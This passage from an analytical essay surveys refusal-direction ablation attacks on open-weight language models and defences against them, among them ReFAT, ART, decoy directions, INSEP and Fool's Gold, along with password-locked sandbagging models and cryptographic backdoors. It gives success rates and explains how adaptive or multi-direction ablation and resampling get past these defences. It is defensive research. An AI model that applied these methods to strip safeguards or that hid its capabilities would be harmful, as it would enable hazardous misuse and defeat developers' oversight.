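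Perpendicular directions aren't necessarily separate mechanisms. When Wollschläger and colleagues ablated one refusal direction, activations in later layers also had a smaller component along a second direction perpendicular to it, because later layers compute from the output of earlier ones. They therefore used a stricter test. Two directions count as independent only if ablating either one leaves the other equally well represented at every layer. Several refusal directions passed this test. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating four of them together worked better than ablating the usual single direction, and adding more brought diminishing returns.

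This is good evidence that refusal has more than one part, but weaker evidence about how many parts it has. Wollschläger and colleagues optimised all their directions towards the same target replies, which they had generated using the ordinary refusal direction. They note that this may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms, and that other regions may remain undiscovered.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) tested whether different kinds of refusal have different directions. They computed a direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, professional advice, requests with missing information and requests that treat the model as a person. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

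Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect. Gemma refused 92 to 100 per cent of harmful requests and 93 to 100 per cent of harmless ones, and the directions differed mainly in how the refusals were worded. One direction produced reminders that the model isn't human, another short expressions of confusion, and others moral objections. Gemma refused nearly every request at these strengths, so small differences between directions wouldn't show up in the figures. But Joad and colleagues also found that refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together at lower strengths.

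Removing directions gave a different result. The table shows the percentage of previously refused harmful requests that each model stopped refusing after ablation:

| Direction ablated | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| From general safety refusals | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Best from any one category | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| From a mixture of all 11 categories | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

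The low figures in the top row are puzzling because the paper's text describes safety refusals as collapsing after ablation of the safety direction, and other researchers have ablated Llama-3-8B without difficulty. The bottom row matters more for an attacker because it still uses a single direction, which Joad and colleagues obtained just by averaging over a wider range of requests.

Joad and colleagues explain the result with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. Refusals of all kinds shared a core set of features, and a larger number of other features appeared only in particular categories of refusal. All three models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and they don't claim that the result holds for much larger models.

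### Why more directions need not mean harder removal

Multiple refusal directions make an attack harder if the attacker has to remove all of them, but not if removing any one is enough. In a cone, ablating any single direction can remove refusals, so having more directions gives the attacker more options.

The independent directions are closer to several padlocks on one door, since removing more of them helps. But the attacker can remove several at once. For perpendicular directions r₁ to rₖ of length 1, the ablation formula becomes

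h' = h − r₁(r₁·h) − r₂(r₂·h) − … − rₖ(rₖ·h)

and the equivalent weight edit extends in the same way. The residual stream of Qwen 2.5 14B has 5,120 dimensions, so removing five of them takes away about 0.1 per cent of the space. Published attacks already remove several directions. According to *INSEP*, one of them breaks a defence that had survived the removal of one direction.

Spreading a refusal over many components may not help either. All components write to the same residual stream, so 30 attention heads in different layers can all contribute to one direction, and a host who ablates that direction at every layer removes all 30 contributions. *Decoy Direction Optimization*, for example, describes refusal in Yi-1.5-9B as distributed or sparse, unlike in models where ablating a single layer removes nearly all refusal. Ordinary ablation at every layer still succeeded on 84.9 per cent of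 harmful requests, almost the same as the 85.1 per cent it achieved on Llama-3-8B.

A refusal mechanism spread across a model would be hard to remove if it used hundreds of directions that the model also needs for other tasks, or if each request needed a different intervention to bypass it. Ordinary refusal training doesn't seem to produce either condition, though some defences try to.

### Training refusals to survive ablation

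The most direct defence is to ablate the refusal during training and teach the model to refuse anyway. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), DeepRefusal and abliteration-resistant tuning (ART) all do this. The developer

1. estimates the refusal direction from the model's current weights;
2. runs the model on harmful requests with that direction removed;
3. adjusts the weights to make harmful replies less likely under those conditions, while keeping normal behaviour as it was;
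4. re-estimates the direction and repeats, since the adjustment may have moved it.

ReFAT and DeepRefusal ablate the refusal direction in a random subset of training runs. ART, which Kuo and colleagues proposed, tries ablating each layer and trains against the ablation that makes harmful text most probable. Extended refusal, a fourth defence, spreads the refusal over many token positions.

If the training works, the model has to refuse by some means other than the removed direction, so refusal becomes more spread out. It may also become more entangled, though the training doesn't require that.

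ReFAT's results vary widely. *Decoy Direction Optimization* reports that on Llama-3-8B it cut the success rate of ordinary ablation from 85.1 to 4.4 per cent. But an automated tool that searches over weight edits still succeeded 85.3 per cent of the time, compared with 88.7 per cent on the undefended model. *INSEP* found ReFAT much less effective against ordinary ablation on Qwen2.5-7B, where it lowered a harm score only from 0.80 to 0.73 on a scale of 0 to 1. The Llama figures come from a published copy of the defended model. For the Qwen figures, the researchers trained their own copies with ReFAT's published settings, which may suit some models better than others.

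ReFAT on Llama-3-8B also comes closest to a refusal that an attacker cannot remove without ruining the model. On MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, the defended model scored 7.37 before any attack and 2.46 after the first round of an ablation attack. *Decoy Direction Optimization* counts this against ReFAT, since a low attack success rate may only show that the model has stopped making sense. For the developer, though, it is a good outcome if an attacked model writes nonsense, provided that the model still works well for ordinary users. After eight rounds, however, the score had recovered to 4.01, and the attack's success rate peaked at 60 per cent of requests. The defence also made the model less useful to ordinary users, because it answered only 60 per cent of harmless requests that look harmful, down from 95 per cent.

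ART helps less than ReFAT does at its best. On the 8B Llama model, it reduced the success rate of ablation from 99 to 65 per cent. Kuo and colleagues suggest combining ART with other defences, but this didn't improve its resistance to ablation, which succeeded 67 per cent of the time with TAR added and 78 per cent with SEAM. Adding TAR did give some protection against fine-tuning, whose success rate fell from 77 to 43 per cent.

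*INSEP* argues that all training against ablation is tied to the estimate of the refusal direction used in that training. An attacker can estimate the direction again from different requests, another layer or another token position. The paper's survey of earlier work found that nobody had tested a defence against ablation with more than one ablation attack, so developers had little evidence about whether these defences would withstand other attacks of this kind.

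### Decoys

Decoy Direction Optimization, published in September 2026, is a masking defence that leaves the original refusal in place and corrupts the attacker's measurement. The developer estimates the refusal direction r from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts, then, in selected layers, takes over MLP neurons that contribute little to the model's output. The simplest version uses one neuron in each selected layer.

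Each neuron computes a, the component of its input along r, and outputs a vector along a decoy direction u, perpendicular to r. The size of this vector is close to zero when a is negative and grows roughly with the square of a when a is large and positive. Harmful prompts therefore produce a much larger decoy signal than harmless ones, so an attacker who takes the difference between the average activations for the two sets of prompts gets a vector that lies mostly along u.

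Suppose that harmful and harmless prompts differ by 2 units along r and that the neurons add a difference of 20 units along u. The attacker measures a difference of (2, 20), written as (amount along r, amount along u), which is about (0.10, 0.995) when scaled to length 1. If some component writes a pure refusal signal of (2, 0), ablating the attacker's direction leaves (1.98, −0.20), so 99 per cent of the refusal signal survives. The ablation would still remove a refusal signal that arrived with its decoy in exactly the average proportion, so the defence relies on the two not always arriving in that proportion.

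A theorem limits how far the attacker's direction can overlap with the true one. For an attacker who removes one direction, it says

overlap ≤ R ÷ (D − S)

where D is the strength of the decoy in the attacker's measurement, S is the strength of everything else in it, and R is the part of S that concerns refusal. With D = 20 and R = S = 2, the overlap is at most 2 ÷ 18, or 0.11. The actual overlap in the example is 0.10.

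Decoys in random directions barely helped, leaving the attack success rate on Llama-3-8B at 72.3 per cent. The developer therefore optimises the directions by repeatedly simulating the attack and adjusting the decoys until ablation changes the model's replies as little as possible. A run takes about two minutes on one data-centre graphics processor. The optimised decoys cut the success rate of ordinary ablation from 85.1 to 1.8 per cent.

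The theorem covers a single, fixed measurement. An adaptive attacker can remove the decoy, measure again with that direction gone, remove whatever turns up next, and continue. *Decoy Direction Optimization* tests up to eight rounds of this on Llama-3-8B. The table compares the decoys with two defences, Circuit Breakers and RepBend, that use fine-tuning to change how a model represents harmful requests. All figures are attack success rates in per cent:

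| Defence | Ordinary ablation | Automated search over weight edits | Worst result in eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 | 88.7 | not reported |
| Circuit Breakers | 1.1 | 24.0 | 75 |
| RepBend | 4.8 | 1.3 | 58 |
| Decoys | 1.8 | 18.0 | 65 |

The 65 per cent comes from a version with eight groups of decoy neurons, while the other two figures for decoys come from the simplest version, so the row combines results from different models. The attack lowered the model's MT-Bench score to as low as 5.82, compared with 7.89 for the original Llama, but the model could still hold a coherent conversation.

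Adding more decoys doesn't solve the problem, because they share a limited amount of signal. If the total strength is B, each of k equally strong decoys can have a strength of at most B ÷ √k. With B = 20, one decoy can have a strength of 20, while four can have 10 each. In one test, attacks on the version with a single kind of decoy succeeded 4 per cent of the time when the attacker removed one direction and 39 per cent of the time when the attacker removed sixteen.

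The defence also assumes that the attacker doesn't have the original model. The attacker may know that the developer used decoys, and attempts to find the altered neurons from the defended model alone only partly worked. But someone with both versions could compare them to find the changed neurons, or just ablate the original. Meta released Llama-3-8B years ago, so adding decoys to it now would achieve nothing. A developer would have to add them before the first release and keep the earlier copy secret, because the whole defence would depend on that secrecy.

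### Making the two groups overlap

INSEP, which researchers at JPMorgan Chase developed, also aims at the attacker's estimate but removes the signal instead of burying it. It trains the model until refused and answered requests look alike along the direction an attacker would compute. Its measure of how far apart the two groups are is

separability = (mean of harmful − mean of harmless)² ÷ (variance of harmful + variance of harmless)

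with every activation measured along that direction. If the means are 4 and 0 and both variances are 1, separability is 16 ÷ 2 = 8. If training brings the means to 0.5 and 0, it falls to 0.125. Dividing by the variances stops the model from lowering the score merely by making all its activations smaller.

At each training step, the developer draws a batch of harmful and harmless prompts, selects the subsets that are easiest to tell apart, and recomputes the direction from them. The developer then adjusts a small set of added parameters to make the harmful and harmless prompts harder to tell apart. Other terms in the objective preserve which prompts the model refuses and which it answers, and another trains it to refuse even after prefilling.

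On Llama-3.2-1B, the squared distance between the two averages fell from 5.06 to 0.05. A score for how well the attacker's direction separates the groups fell from 0.997 to 0.488, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The model kept refusing, so its refusals must depend on something else.

The groups were still almost perfectly separable along another direction, which accounts for how the activations vary together. Ablating that direction produced a harm score of only 0.04, about the same as the failed standard attack, compared with 0.40 on the undefended model. The direction already separated the groups at the first layer, before the model could have done much to work out whether to refuse, so it probably tracks the subject of a request. This fits Zhao and colleagues' earlier finding that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately.

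### Safe because it is broken

*INSEP* compares seven defences, including its own, under five attacks on eight models of 1 to 14 billion parameters. Four of the attacks edit weights, and the fifth is prefilling. The researchers ranked the defences by a composite score:

composite = (1 − harm) × lowest of (coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × share of MMLU score kept

Coherence is the share of replies that are well-formed text, directness is the share that address the question, and over-refusal is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. The MMLU factor can't exceed 1, so a defence gets no credit for raising the MMLU score.

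The score multiplies these terms because a model can look safe when it is only broken. A harm classifier gives gibberish and evasive replies the same low score as a proper refusal. On Llama-3.2-1B, a defence called latent adversarial training (LAT) had a harm score of just 0.003, far below the undefended model's 0.60. It also refused 87 per cent of harmless requests and kept only 66 per cent of the original MMLU score. Its composite is therefore

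0.997 × 0.13 × 0.66 ≈ 0.09

while the undefended model gets 0.38. Ranked by harm alone, LAT would have come first on that model. ART had a milder form of the same problem. Given a harmful request, its version of this small Llama often replied that it wasn't sure what the user wanted but was happy to help. When the researchers followed up on 163 such replies, none led to a harmful answer, and nearly all the follow-ups got the same sentence again. That is safe enough, but the model gave similar replies to some harmless requests.

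The table shows average composites over the eight models. AMRA, which replaces the refusal signal with random substitutes, has results for only seven. The right-hand column uses the most successful of the five attacks on each model instead of their average.

| Defence | Average over attacks | Most successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| INSEP | 0.799 | 0.741 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.563 | 0.323 |
| ART | 0.556 | 0.403 |
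| LAT | 0.517 | 0.215 |
| Booster | 0.474 | 0.225 |
| None | 0.469 | 0.170 |
| ReFAT | 0.391 | 0.230 |
| AMRA | 0.378 | 0.326 |

INSEP's lead is large, and its score falls by only 7 per cent when the attacker picks the best attack, a smaller proportion than any other defence loses. But its developers designed the score and ran the comparison, using the published settings for every rival. When they tuned the settings on Qwen2.5-7B, Circuit Breakers' score rose from 0.459 to 0.763, closing most of the gap with the 0.864 that INSEP scored without tuning. The comparison did not include Decoy Direction Optimization or its eight-round attack.

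A slightly more flexible attacker also did better against INSEP. The defence trains on activations at the last token of the prompt, and an attacker who used the preceding token instead raised the harm score on Llama-3.2-1B from 0.04 to 0.13. Searching over the last five positions as well as the layers raised it to 0.33 in the worst case. Training INSEP on all five positions reduced that to 0.13. Developers can keep improving a defence in this way, but only against attacks they have thought of.

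### Hidden from whom

*INSEP* does not test an attacker who optimises a new direction on the defended model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on ordinary models. That search uses changes in the model's replies and doesn't need the two groups' averages to differ, so INSEP's training doesn't block it directly. The search might still fail if no small set of directions carries the refusal any longer. *INSEP* states that the defence is "not an impossibility result against every attacker".

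INSEP and the decoys hide a refusal from one estimator, the difference between averages, at least in the models tested. This is much weaker than hiding it from every known method or making it impossible to find in principle. It could still delay attempts to remove the refusal, because the popular tools depend on that estimate.

Neither defence hides a refusal from every known method. Eight rounds of re-estimation got past the decoys on most requests. INSEP gave almost no protection against fine-tuning. After 100 steps on harmful examples, the defended Llama-3.2-1B had a harm score of 0.72, compared with 0.73 for the undefended one. Fine-tuning counts here because step 4 allows any intervention the attacker has the resources for, including an equivalent edit to the weights, and 100 steps on a model that small take very little compute. INSEP's developers treat fine-tuning as a separate threat,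 which is reasonable when comparing defences against ablation.

Showing that a refusal is hidden in principle would require an argument that covers methods nobody has invented yet. It would also have to account for the feedback an attacker gets from visible refusals. The decoy theorem isn't such an argument, because it stops applying once the attacker measures again. Cryptography can hide some computations this strongly, but none of the defences here uses it.

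The objection therefore weakens step 4 for attackers who rely on one standard tool, but it does not refute the existence claim. No model in these studies showed complete entanglement, which could have undermined that claim. Even ReFAT's Llama, which ablation damaged badly at first, recovered some of its quality as the attack went on. Running the gradient search against INSEP on a few mid-sized models would reveal more about how well a refusal can be hidden than another comparison using the attacks INSEP was built to resist.

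## Capabilities locked with a key or replaced by false answers

The last step of the argument, that only a missing capability withstands control over inference, depends on there being no option between a model that won't answer and one that can't. There may be at least two. A developer can lock a capability so that it works only with a secret key, or train the model to give false answers once someone has disabled its refusals.

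### An answer combined with a key

Suppose a developer wants a model to contain the four-bit answer 0110 without revealing it to everyone who downloads the file. The developer picks a random key, 1011, and combines it with the answer by exclusive-or, which gives 1 where two bits differ and 0 where they match:

0110 ⊕ 1011 = 1101

The released model contains only 1101. Anyone with the key can apply it again to recover the answer, because 1101 ⊕ 1011 = 0110.

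A host without the key can read 1101 but can't tell which answer it came from. The key 1101 would give 0000, the key 0010 would give 1111, and each of the other 14 keys would give a different answer. All 16 answers remain as likely as they were before the host looked. The host can make the model output any of them, but nothing in the file shows which one is right, so neither control over inference nor unlimited computing power helps.

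Cryptographers call this a one-time pad. The key must be as long as the answer, and the developer must never reuse it. If the same key also locked a second answer, 1100, the model would contain 0111 as well. Combining the two stored values gives 1010, the same result as combining the two answers, so anyone who knew one answer could work out the other.

Practical encryption protects a lot of data with a short key. Finding the key takes a great deal of computation but is not impossible. The 100 on-off values in the toy network were a lock of this kind.

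The length of the key determines which part of the argument fails. If one short key unlocks every answer, a working intervention exists, and the host could choose it before choosing a request, but the search claim is false. With a one-time pad, each answer has its own key that is as long as the answer, so setting the right key amounts to typing in the answer. The existence claim excludes such interventions, so in this case it is false too.

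### A key admits people, not requests

A refusal depends on the request, so the same person can get an explanation of how vaccines work but not instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous. A lock gives anyone with the key access to everything behind it, whatever they intend to do, and keeps everyone else out, however good their reasons. A locked model could distinguish between requests only by unlocking the acceptable ones itself, and then the key would have to be in the model's file, where the host could read it.

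For the general public, then, a locked capability is the same as a missing one. Only the people the developer gives the key to, such as vetted laboratories, can use it. The developer could also give those people access to the model on its own computers, so the main advantage of a lock is that they can run the model on theirs.

If the key leaks, the developer can't change the lock on copies that people have already downloaded. A laboratory that runs the unlocked model has control over inference, so one employee could publish the unlocked weights even if the key stays secret. Giving each laboratory a different key might help identify the source of a leak but wouldn't undo it.

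Locking a capability is also harder than locking a four-bit answer. A model computes its answers to new questions, so the developer would have to encrypt the weights it uses to compute them. If the model also uses those weights to answer ordinary chemistry questions, encrypting them blocks those answers too.

### Password-locked models

Researchers have trained simpler locks into language models to test ways of uncovering hidden abilities. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered programming problems as badly as the small Pythia-1B unless the prompt contained the password.

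They then fine-tuned the locked models on correct solutions, without using the password. On tasks with long answers, a single solution often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions from MMLU required a few hundred correct answers, perhaps because one letter gives the model less to learn from than a full solution. Unlocking one subject usually unlocked others, even when each had its own password.

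An attacker may not have correct solutions to a dangerous problem. Training the locked model on solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B, recovered only part of the hidden ability. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the locked model when it answered correctly. This recovered most of the ability in programming but worked less well in mathematics, where the locked model imitated Pythia-1B so closely that it rarely produced a correct answer to reward. The method also requires an attacker who can recognise correct answers.

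These locks are weak because the password only switches the model between two behaviors, much as p(x) does in the toy network. The model doesn't use the password to work out the answer, and the full ability is in the weights whether or not the password is given. Locks trained in from the start are also weak. In an experiment with very small models, unlocking those locked from the start took two to four times as much data as unlocking those locked later, but the amount was still small.

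A host doesn't need to fine-tune the model either. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that changing activations worked as well as fine-tuning on eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. ("Sandbagging" means deliberately performing below one's ability.) The same approach unlocked three code-writing models, although earlier researchers had reported that only fine-tuning worked on that task. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports unlocking hidden abilities by intervening on selected attention heads, with little effect on accuracy when the model isn't sandbagging.

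These results suggest that password locks are weak, but they don't show that every trained lock is equally easy to open. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide an ability for reasons of their own. Greenblatt and colleagues also didn't try to protect their locks, for example by combining them with a self-destructing defence.

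### Why training can't install a cryptographic lock

Research on backdoors gives a more general reason to doubt trained locks. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a secret trigger. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that an attacker installs through labelled training examples, some with the trigger and some without. If the training succeeds, the model has learned to tell the two apart. Anyone else with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, training can't install it.

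Kaneko tested this on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. The attacker trained a model on 10,000 triggers, and a defender with equally many labelled examples trained another to recognise them. The table shows the accuracy of each on new lists, where guessing would score 50 per cent:

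| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

The attacker's models scored 82 to 87 per cent on the hard rule's training examples, so they had memorised many of them without learning the rule.

Refusal training also works through examples and rewards, so by the same reasoning it can't make a model refuse under a condition that is cryptographically hard to learn. Kaneko's proof assumes that the defender has examples of the trigger. A defender who has never seen a backdoor triggered may have none, but anyone can collect examples of a model refusing, so the reasoning applies especially well to refusals. The proof concerns learning the rule, though, and doesn't show how to remove the behaviour.

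### Locks written directly into the weights

A developer who wants a lock as strong as encryption therefore has to write it into the weights by some means other than ordinary training. Draguns and colleagues did this in *Unelicitable backdoors via cryptographic transformer circuits* (2024) by compiling cryptographic operations into transformer components and putting them in a language model. According to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), no attacker with realistic computing power can trigger the resulting behaviour without the secret, even with full access to the weights. The same paper notes that the construction isn't fully undetectable. A host might therefore notice such a circuit and delete it, but deleting it wouldn't reveal the locked behaviour.

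This is the best evidence that a transformer can have a capability that is neither absent nor guarded only by refusal. But it concerns a small circuit guarding a chosen behaviour, not a broad skill such as planning chemical syntheses. Draguns and colleagues were also studying a threat from malicious developers, who want a backdoor that safety testers can't trigger.

Like the secret pattern in the toy network, cryptography gives no protection against inference control if the model uses it only for a yes-or-no check. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes such a backdoor, based on digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can sign a message, but anyone with the corresponding public key can check the signature. The backdoor adds this check to a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, such as loan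 applications to approve or reject. The classifier treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier's normal decision.

Without the signing key, nobody can feasibly find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, even after reading the whole network. But the construction doesn't disguise the signature check, so a host who locates it can overwrite its result without finding such an input.

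### Undetectable is not the same as unremovable

Goldwasser and colleagues also built a backdoor that is undetectable even to someone with the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the normal training algorithm on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Telling the result from a normally trained model would require solving a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible. However, the attacker activates the backdoor by adding the same secret pattern to any input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the pattern by subtraction and reuse it.

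This result doesn't carry over directly to language models. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that it covers networks with a single layer whose weights come from a known random distribution, and the weights of a pretrained model have no such known distribution. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) tries to extend the result to deeper networks, with backdoors that even a detector with unlimited computing power would miss.

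"Undetectable" means that nobody can tell whether a backdoor is there. It doesn't mean that nobody can remove it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare removal to washing one's hands, which gets rid of germs that nobody can see and does no harm if there are none. They illustrate this with a program that adds numbers modulo n, meaning that it keeps only the remainder after dividing by n, and gets a random 15 per cent of questions wrong. With n = 100, a user who wants 20 + 30 can pick a random number, say 45, and ask the program for three results:

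20 + 45 = 65

30 − 45 = 85 (modulo 100)

65 + 85 = 50 (modulo 100)

The user never asks for 20 + 30 directly, so it doesn't matter whether someone has tampered with the model's answer to that question. All three results are correct about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³), so repeating the procedure with new random numbers and taking the most common result almost always gives the right answer.

The method works because addition lets the user replace one question with several random ones. The 2024 paper proves similar results for a few other well-structured kinds of function, including linear functions and polynomials. Nobody has shown that answers to ordinary questions in English have a comparable structure.

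Someone who cleans a backdoored model wants to remove the hidden behaviour, while an attacker who faces a locked capability wants to use it. An attacker who faces a refusal wants to remove it and already knows it is there, so theorems about undetectable backdoors do not protect refusals.

### A refusal that the host cannot read

Obfuscation might, in theory, combine the strengths of locks and refusals. An ideal obfuscator would rewrite a model, including its refusals, so that the host could learn nothing from the file that it couldn't learn from the model's answers. Setting internal values would then be no more useful than prompting, and the model could still decide whether to refuse each request. This would refute the search claim without relying on a secret key that could leak.

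In 2001, cryptographers proved that no method can do this for every program. A weaker form called indistinguishability obfuscation is possible under standard assumptions, and *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* describes how other researchers have used it to design hidden backdoors for language models. But *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* calls this form of obfuscation impractical, and its security guarantee is too weak to ensure that a refusal would stay in place. Even if it became practical, the refusal's protection would come from rewriting the program, not from training.

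### False answers after an attack

Russinovich's defence, Fool's Gold, dates from August 2026 and takes the opposite approach. It assumes that the attacker will remove the refusals and tries to make the resulting answers unreliable. To prepare a model, the developer

1. ablates a copy, collects its answers to hazardous requests, and has it rewrite each answer with one critical detail wrong;
2. trains the model to give these false answers while simulating ablation, and to behave as before when there is no ablation;
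3. samples new answers under simulated ablation and trains the model to prefer the ones that a judge model considers fatally flawed.

The second step is essential. When Russinovich skipped it, the finished model gave fatally flawed answers only 4.7 per cent of the time.

He used a harmless test to check that simulating the attack is what ties the new behaviour to it. He trained Qwen3-14B to begin its replies to certain prompts with a fixed marker phrase. One version learned this under simulated ablation, while the other learned it in the ordinary way. He trained each version three times and measured the average probability of the marker on 101 new prompts, before and after a real ablation:

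| Training | Before ablation | After ablation |
|---|---|---|
| With simulated ablation | 0.55% | 99.98% |
| Ordinary | 78.31% | 0.14% |

Ablation switched the marker off in the ordinary version and on in the other. Nearly all of the 0.55 per cent average came from one of the three runs, at 1.64 per cent, while the other two were below 0.01 per cent. So a developer can train a behaviour that the attacker's edit triggers. Unlike with a password, the attacker supplies the trigger without meaning to. The experiment doesn't show that the same training can make hazardous answers false, since repeating a phrase is much easier than inventing a plausible error.

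### How often the answers were wrong

Russinovich tested that separately on eight models, using chemical and biological requests that had played no part in training. After a fresh ablation, a judge model, GPT-4.1, checked the critical details of each answer. It recorded a fatal flaw if the procedure would fail as written and a layperson wouldn't know why. The table gives the percentage of answers with such a flaw, with the figures for two undefended models (Qwen3-14B and GLM-4.5-Air) worked out from the reported differences:

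| Model | Undefended | With Fool's Gold |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14 | 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 13 | 51 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 7 | 65 |
| Qwen3-14B | 19 | 90 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 45 | 73 |
| gemma-4-31B | 2 | 86 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 6 | 62 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10 | 51 |

To pass, a model had to give fatally flawed answers at least 40 per cent of the time while keeping its refusals, its willingness to answer harmless requests and its mathematics score. Seven of the eight models passed, with rates between 51 and 90 per cent, and Qwen3.5-9B failed. The pass for gpt-oss-20b means less than the others because its rate was already above 40 per cent without the defence. On a further set of 100 prompts, the defence raised its rate by only about 14 points.

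The undefended column is also relevant to step 2, because the judge checked the dangerous answers for correctness. It found fatal flaws in fewer than a fifth of the answers from every model except gpt-oss-20b, which suggests ablated models can often give hazardous procedures without an obvious critical error. But a human expert who re-examined a sample was stricter, confirming 86 per cent of the fatal flaws the judge had reported and finding fatal flaws in 40 per cent of the answers the judge had passed, excluding cases the expert couldn't decide. Adjusting for this roughly halves the estimated benefit of Fool's Gold and makes the undefended models look less competent.

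### What the attacker can still see

A fluent false answer can hide a failed attack from the attacker, whereas a refusal makes the failure obvious. Russinovich used reinforcement learning to reward a defended version of Qwen3-14B for complying with hazardous requests, without checking whether its answers were true. The model stopped refusing and scored well on compliance, but between 53 and 65 per cent of its answers were fatally flawed, compared with 7 to 8 per cent for an undefended model given the same training. Judging by compliance alone, an attacker would have thought both attacks equally successful.

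Fool's Gold therefore relies on users' inability to tell correct answers from false ones, the one gap in their knowledge that sharing an edited file can't fill. If someone uploads an ablated copy of a defended model, everyone who downloads it gets the false answers too.

Attackers can get around this defence in several ways, such as asking the same question many times and combining the replies, since correct details may recur while false ones vary. In a test of only 24 prompts per model, this produced fully usable answers on two prompts (8.3 per cent) for Qwen3-14B but on fifteen (62.5 per cent) for Qwen3.5-27B, which had passed the main test. The defence seems to work best when a model repeats the same falsehood, because the replies then agree on the wrong detail.

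An attacker who can check answers gets correct procedures more often. In a test on Qwen3-14B, the share of prompts with a completely correct procedure rose from about 4 per cent with no checking to 42 per cent when the attacker could check every critical detail. A fifth of the critical details never appeared correctly in any reply, so checking couldn't recover them, but an attacker with another source of correct information could fill those gaps. Russinovich's main claim for the defence doesn't cover attackers who already have verified answers.

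A public copy of the undefended model makes this defence pointless, as it does for decoys that protect the refusal itself. Russinovich's tests used models that were already public, so they show only what the method could do for a future release.

The false answers also appear only after someone has edited the refusals out of the model. In a test on Qwen3-14B, when prompts got past the refusals without any editing, 19 per cent of the answers were fatally flawed, about the same as for the undefended model. Fool's Gold therefore depends on other safeguards to stop such prompts, and an attacker who has the weights can use either editing or prompting, whichever is easier. It also does little against fraud or propaganda, because persuasive writing has no critical quantity or step to falsify.

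### When a false answer is dangerous

A procedure that fails can still be dangerous. Someone who follows altered instructions for a chemical process may cause a fire or a toxic release, endangering themselves and people nearby. In an audit of 448 answers, Russinovich found that 6.9 per cent of those from defended models might increase the hazard, compared with 1.3 per cent of the naturally flawed answers from undefended models. Among the false answers written for training, the share was 8.8 per cent. He treats reliably producing safe false answers as an unsolved problem.

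A developer could try to avoid this by choosing only errors that make a procedure inert. But such errors may be easier for an attacker to recognise, and checking them requires experts in every hazardous subject the model covers. A refusal has neither problem, since it doesn't give anyone a dangerous instruction.

False answers can also reach people who mean no harm. Some people ablate models for legitimate work, such as summarising criminal cases, and others download edited models without knowing how the original was trained. The errors spread beyond the chemical and biological requests used in training to procedures in other harmful subjects. Even before any attack, the defended gpt-oss-20b gave specific wrong answers to harmless laboratory protocol questions about 5 percentage points more often than the original did.

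Russinovich argues that a developer should disclose the defence so that users of modified copies know they may get confident but false answers. Disclosure would also warn attackers to check the answers, but that needn't defeat the defence, because an attacker who knows that many answers are false still has to find out which ones. Russinovich has not released any of the defended models.

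## What absence of a capability means and whether it survives

The second half of step 5 recommends leaving a dangerous capability out of a released model, because a host can't use something the model doesn't have. But if a model never explains how to grow a virus, someone who sees only its replies can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has it and doesn't reveal it.

### Four senses of absence

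Someone who says that a model lacks a capability may mean any of these things:

- absent in ordinary use: the model never does the task when people simply ask;
- absent under prompting: no prompt makes the model do the task, however cleverly someone writes it;
- absent under intervention: no change to the activations, and no equivalent edit to the weights, makes the model do the task;
- costly to teach: nobody can train the model to do the task without spending more than some stated amount on data, computing and expert time.

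If a model's refusal never failed in ordinary use, the capability it blocks would be absent in ordinary use. If the refusal also withstood every jailbreak, the capability would be absent under prompting. A capability that is absent under intervention is also absent under prompting, because a host can set the model's activations to whatever a prompt would have produced.

A capability can be absent from a model and still be easy to teach. No intervention will make a model play a card game it has never come across, but a short course of fine-tuning might teach it the rules. A capability behind a cryptographic lock is present, and some intervention would unlock it, but finding that intervention may take too much computation.

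Step 5 is about control over inference, so absence under intervention is enough for the conclusion as stated. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs the capability to be hard to teach, since an attacker can train the model further. Saying that the model "never had" a capability describes its training history, which is good evidence of absence under intervention but much weaker evidence of how hard the capability would be to teach.

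### Eliciting an answer and supplying it

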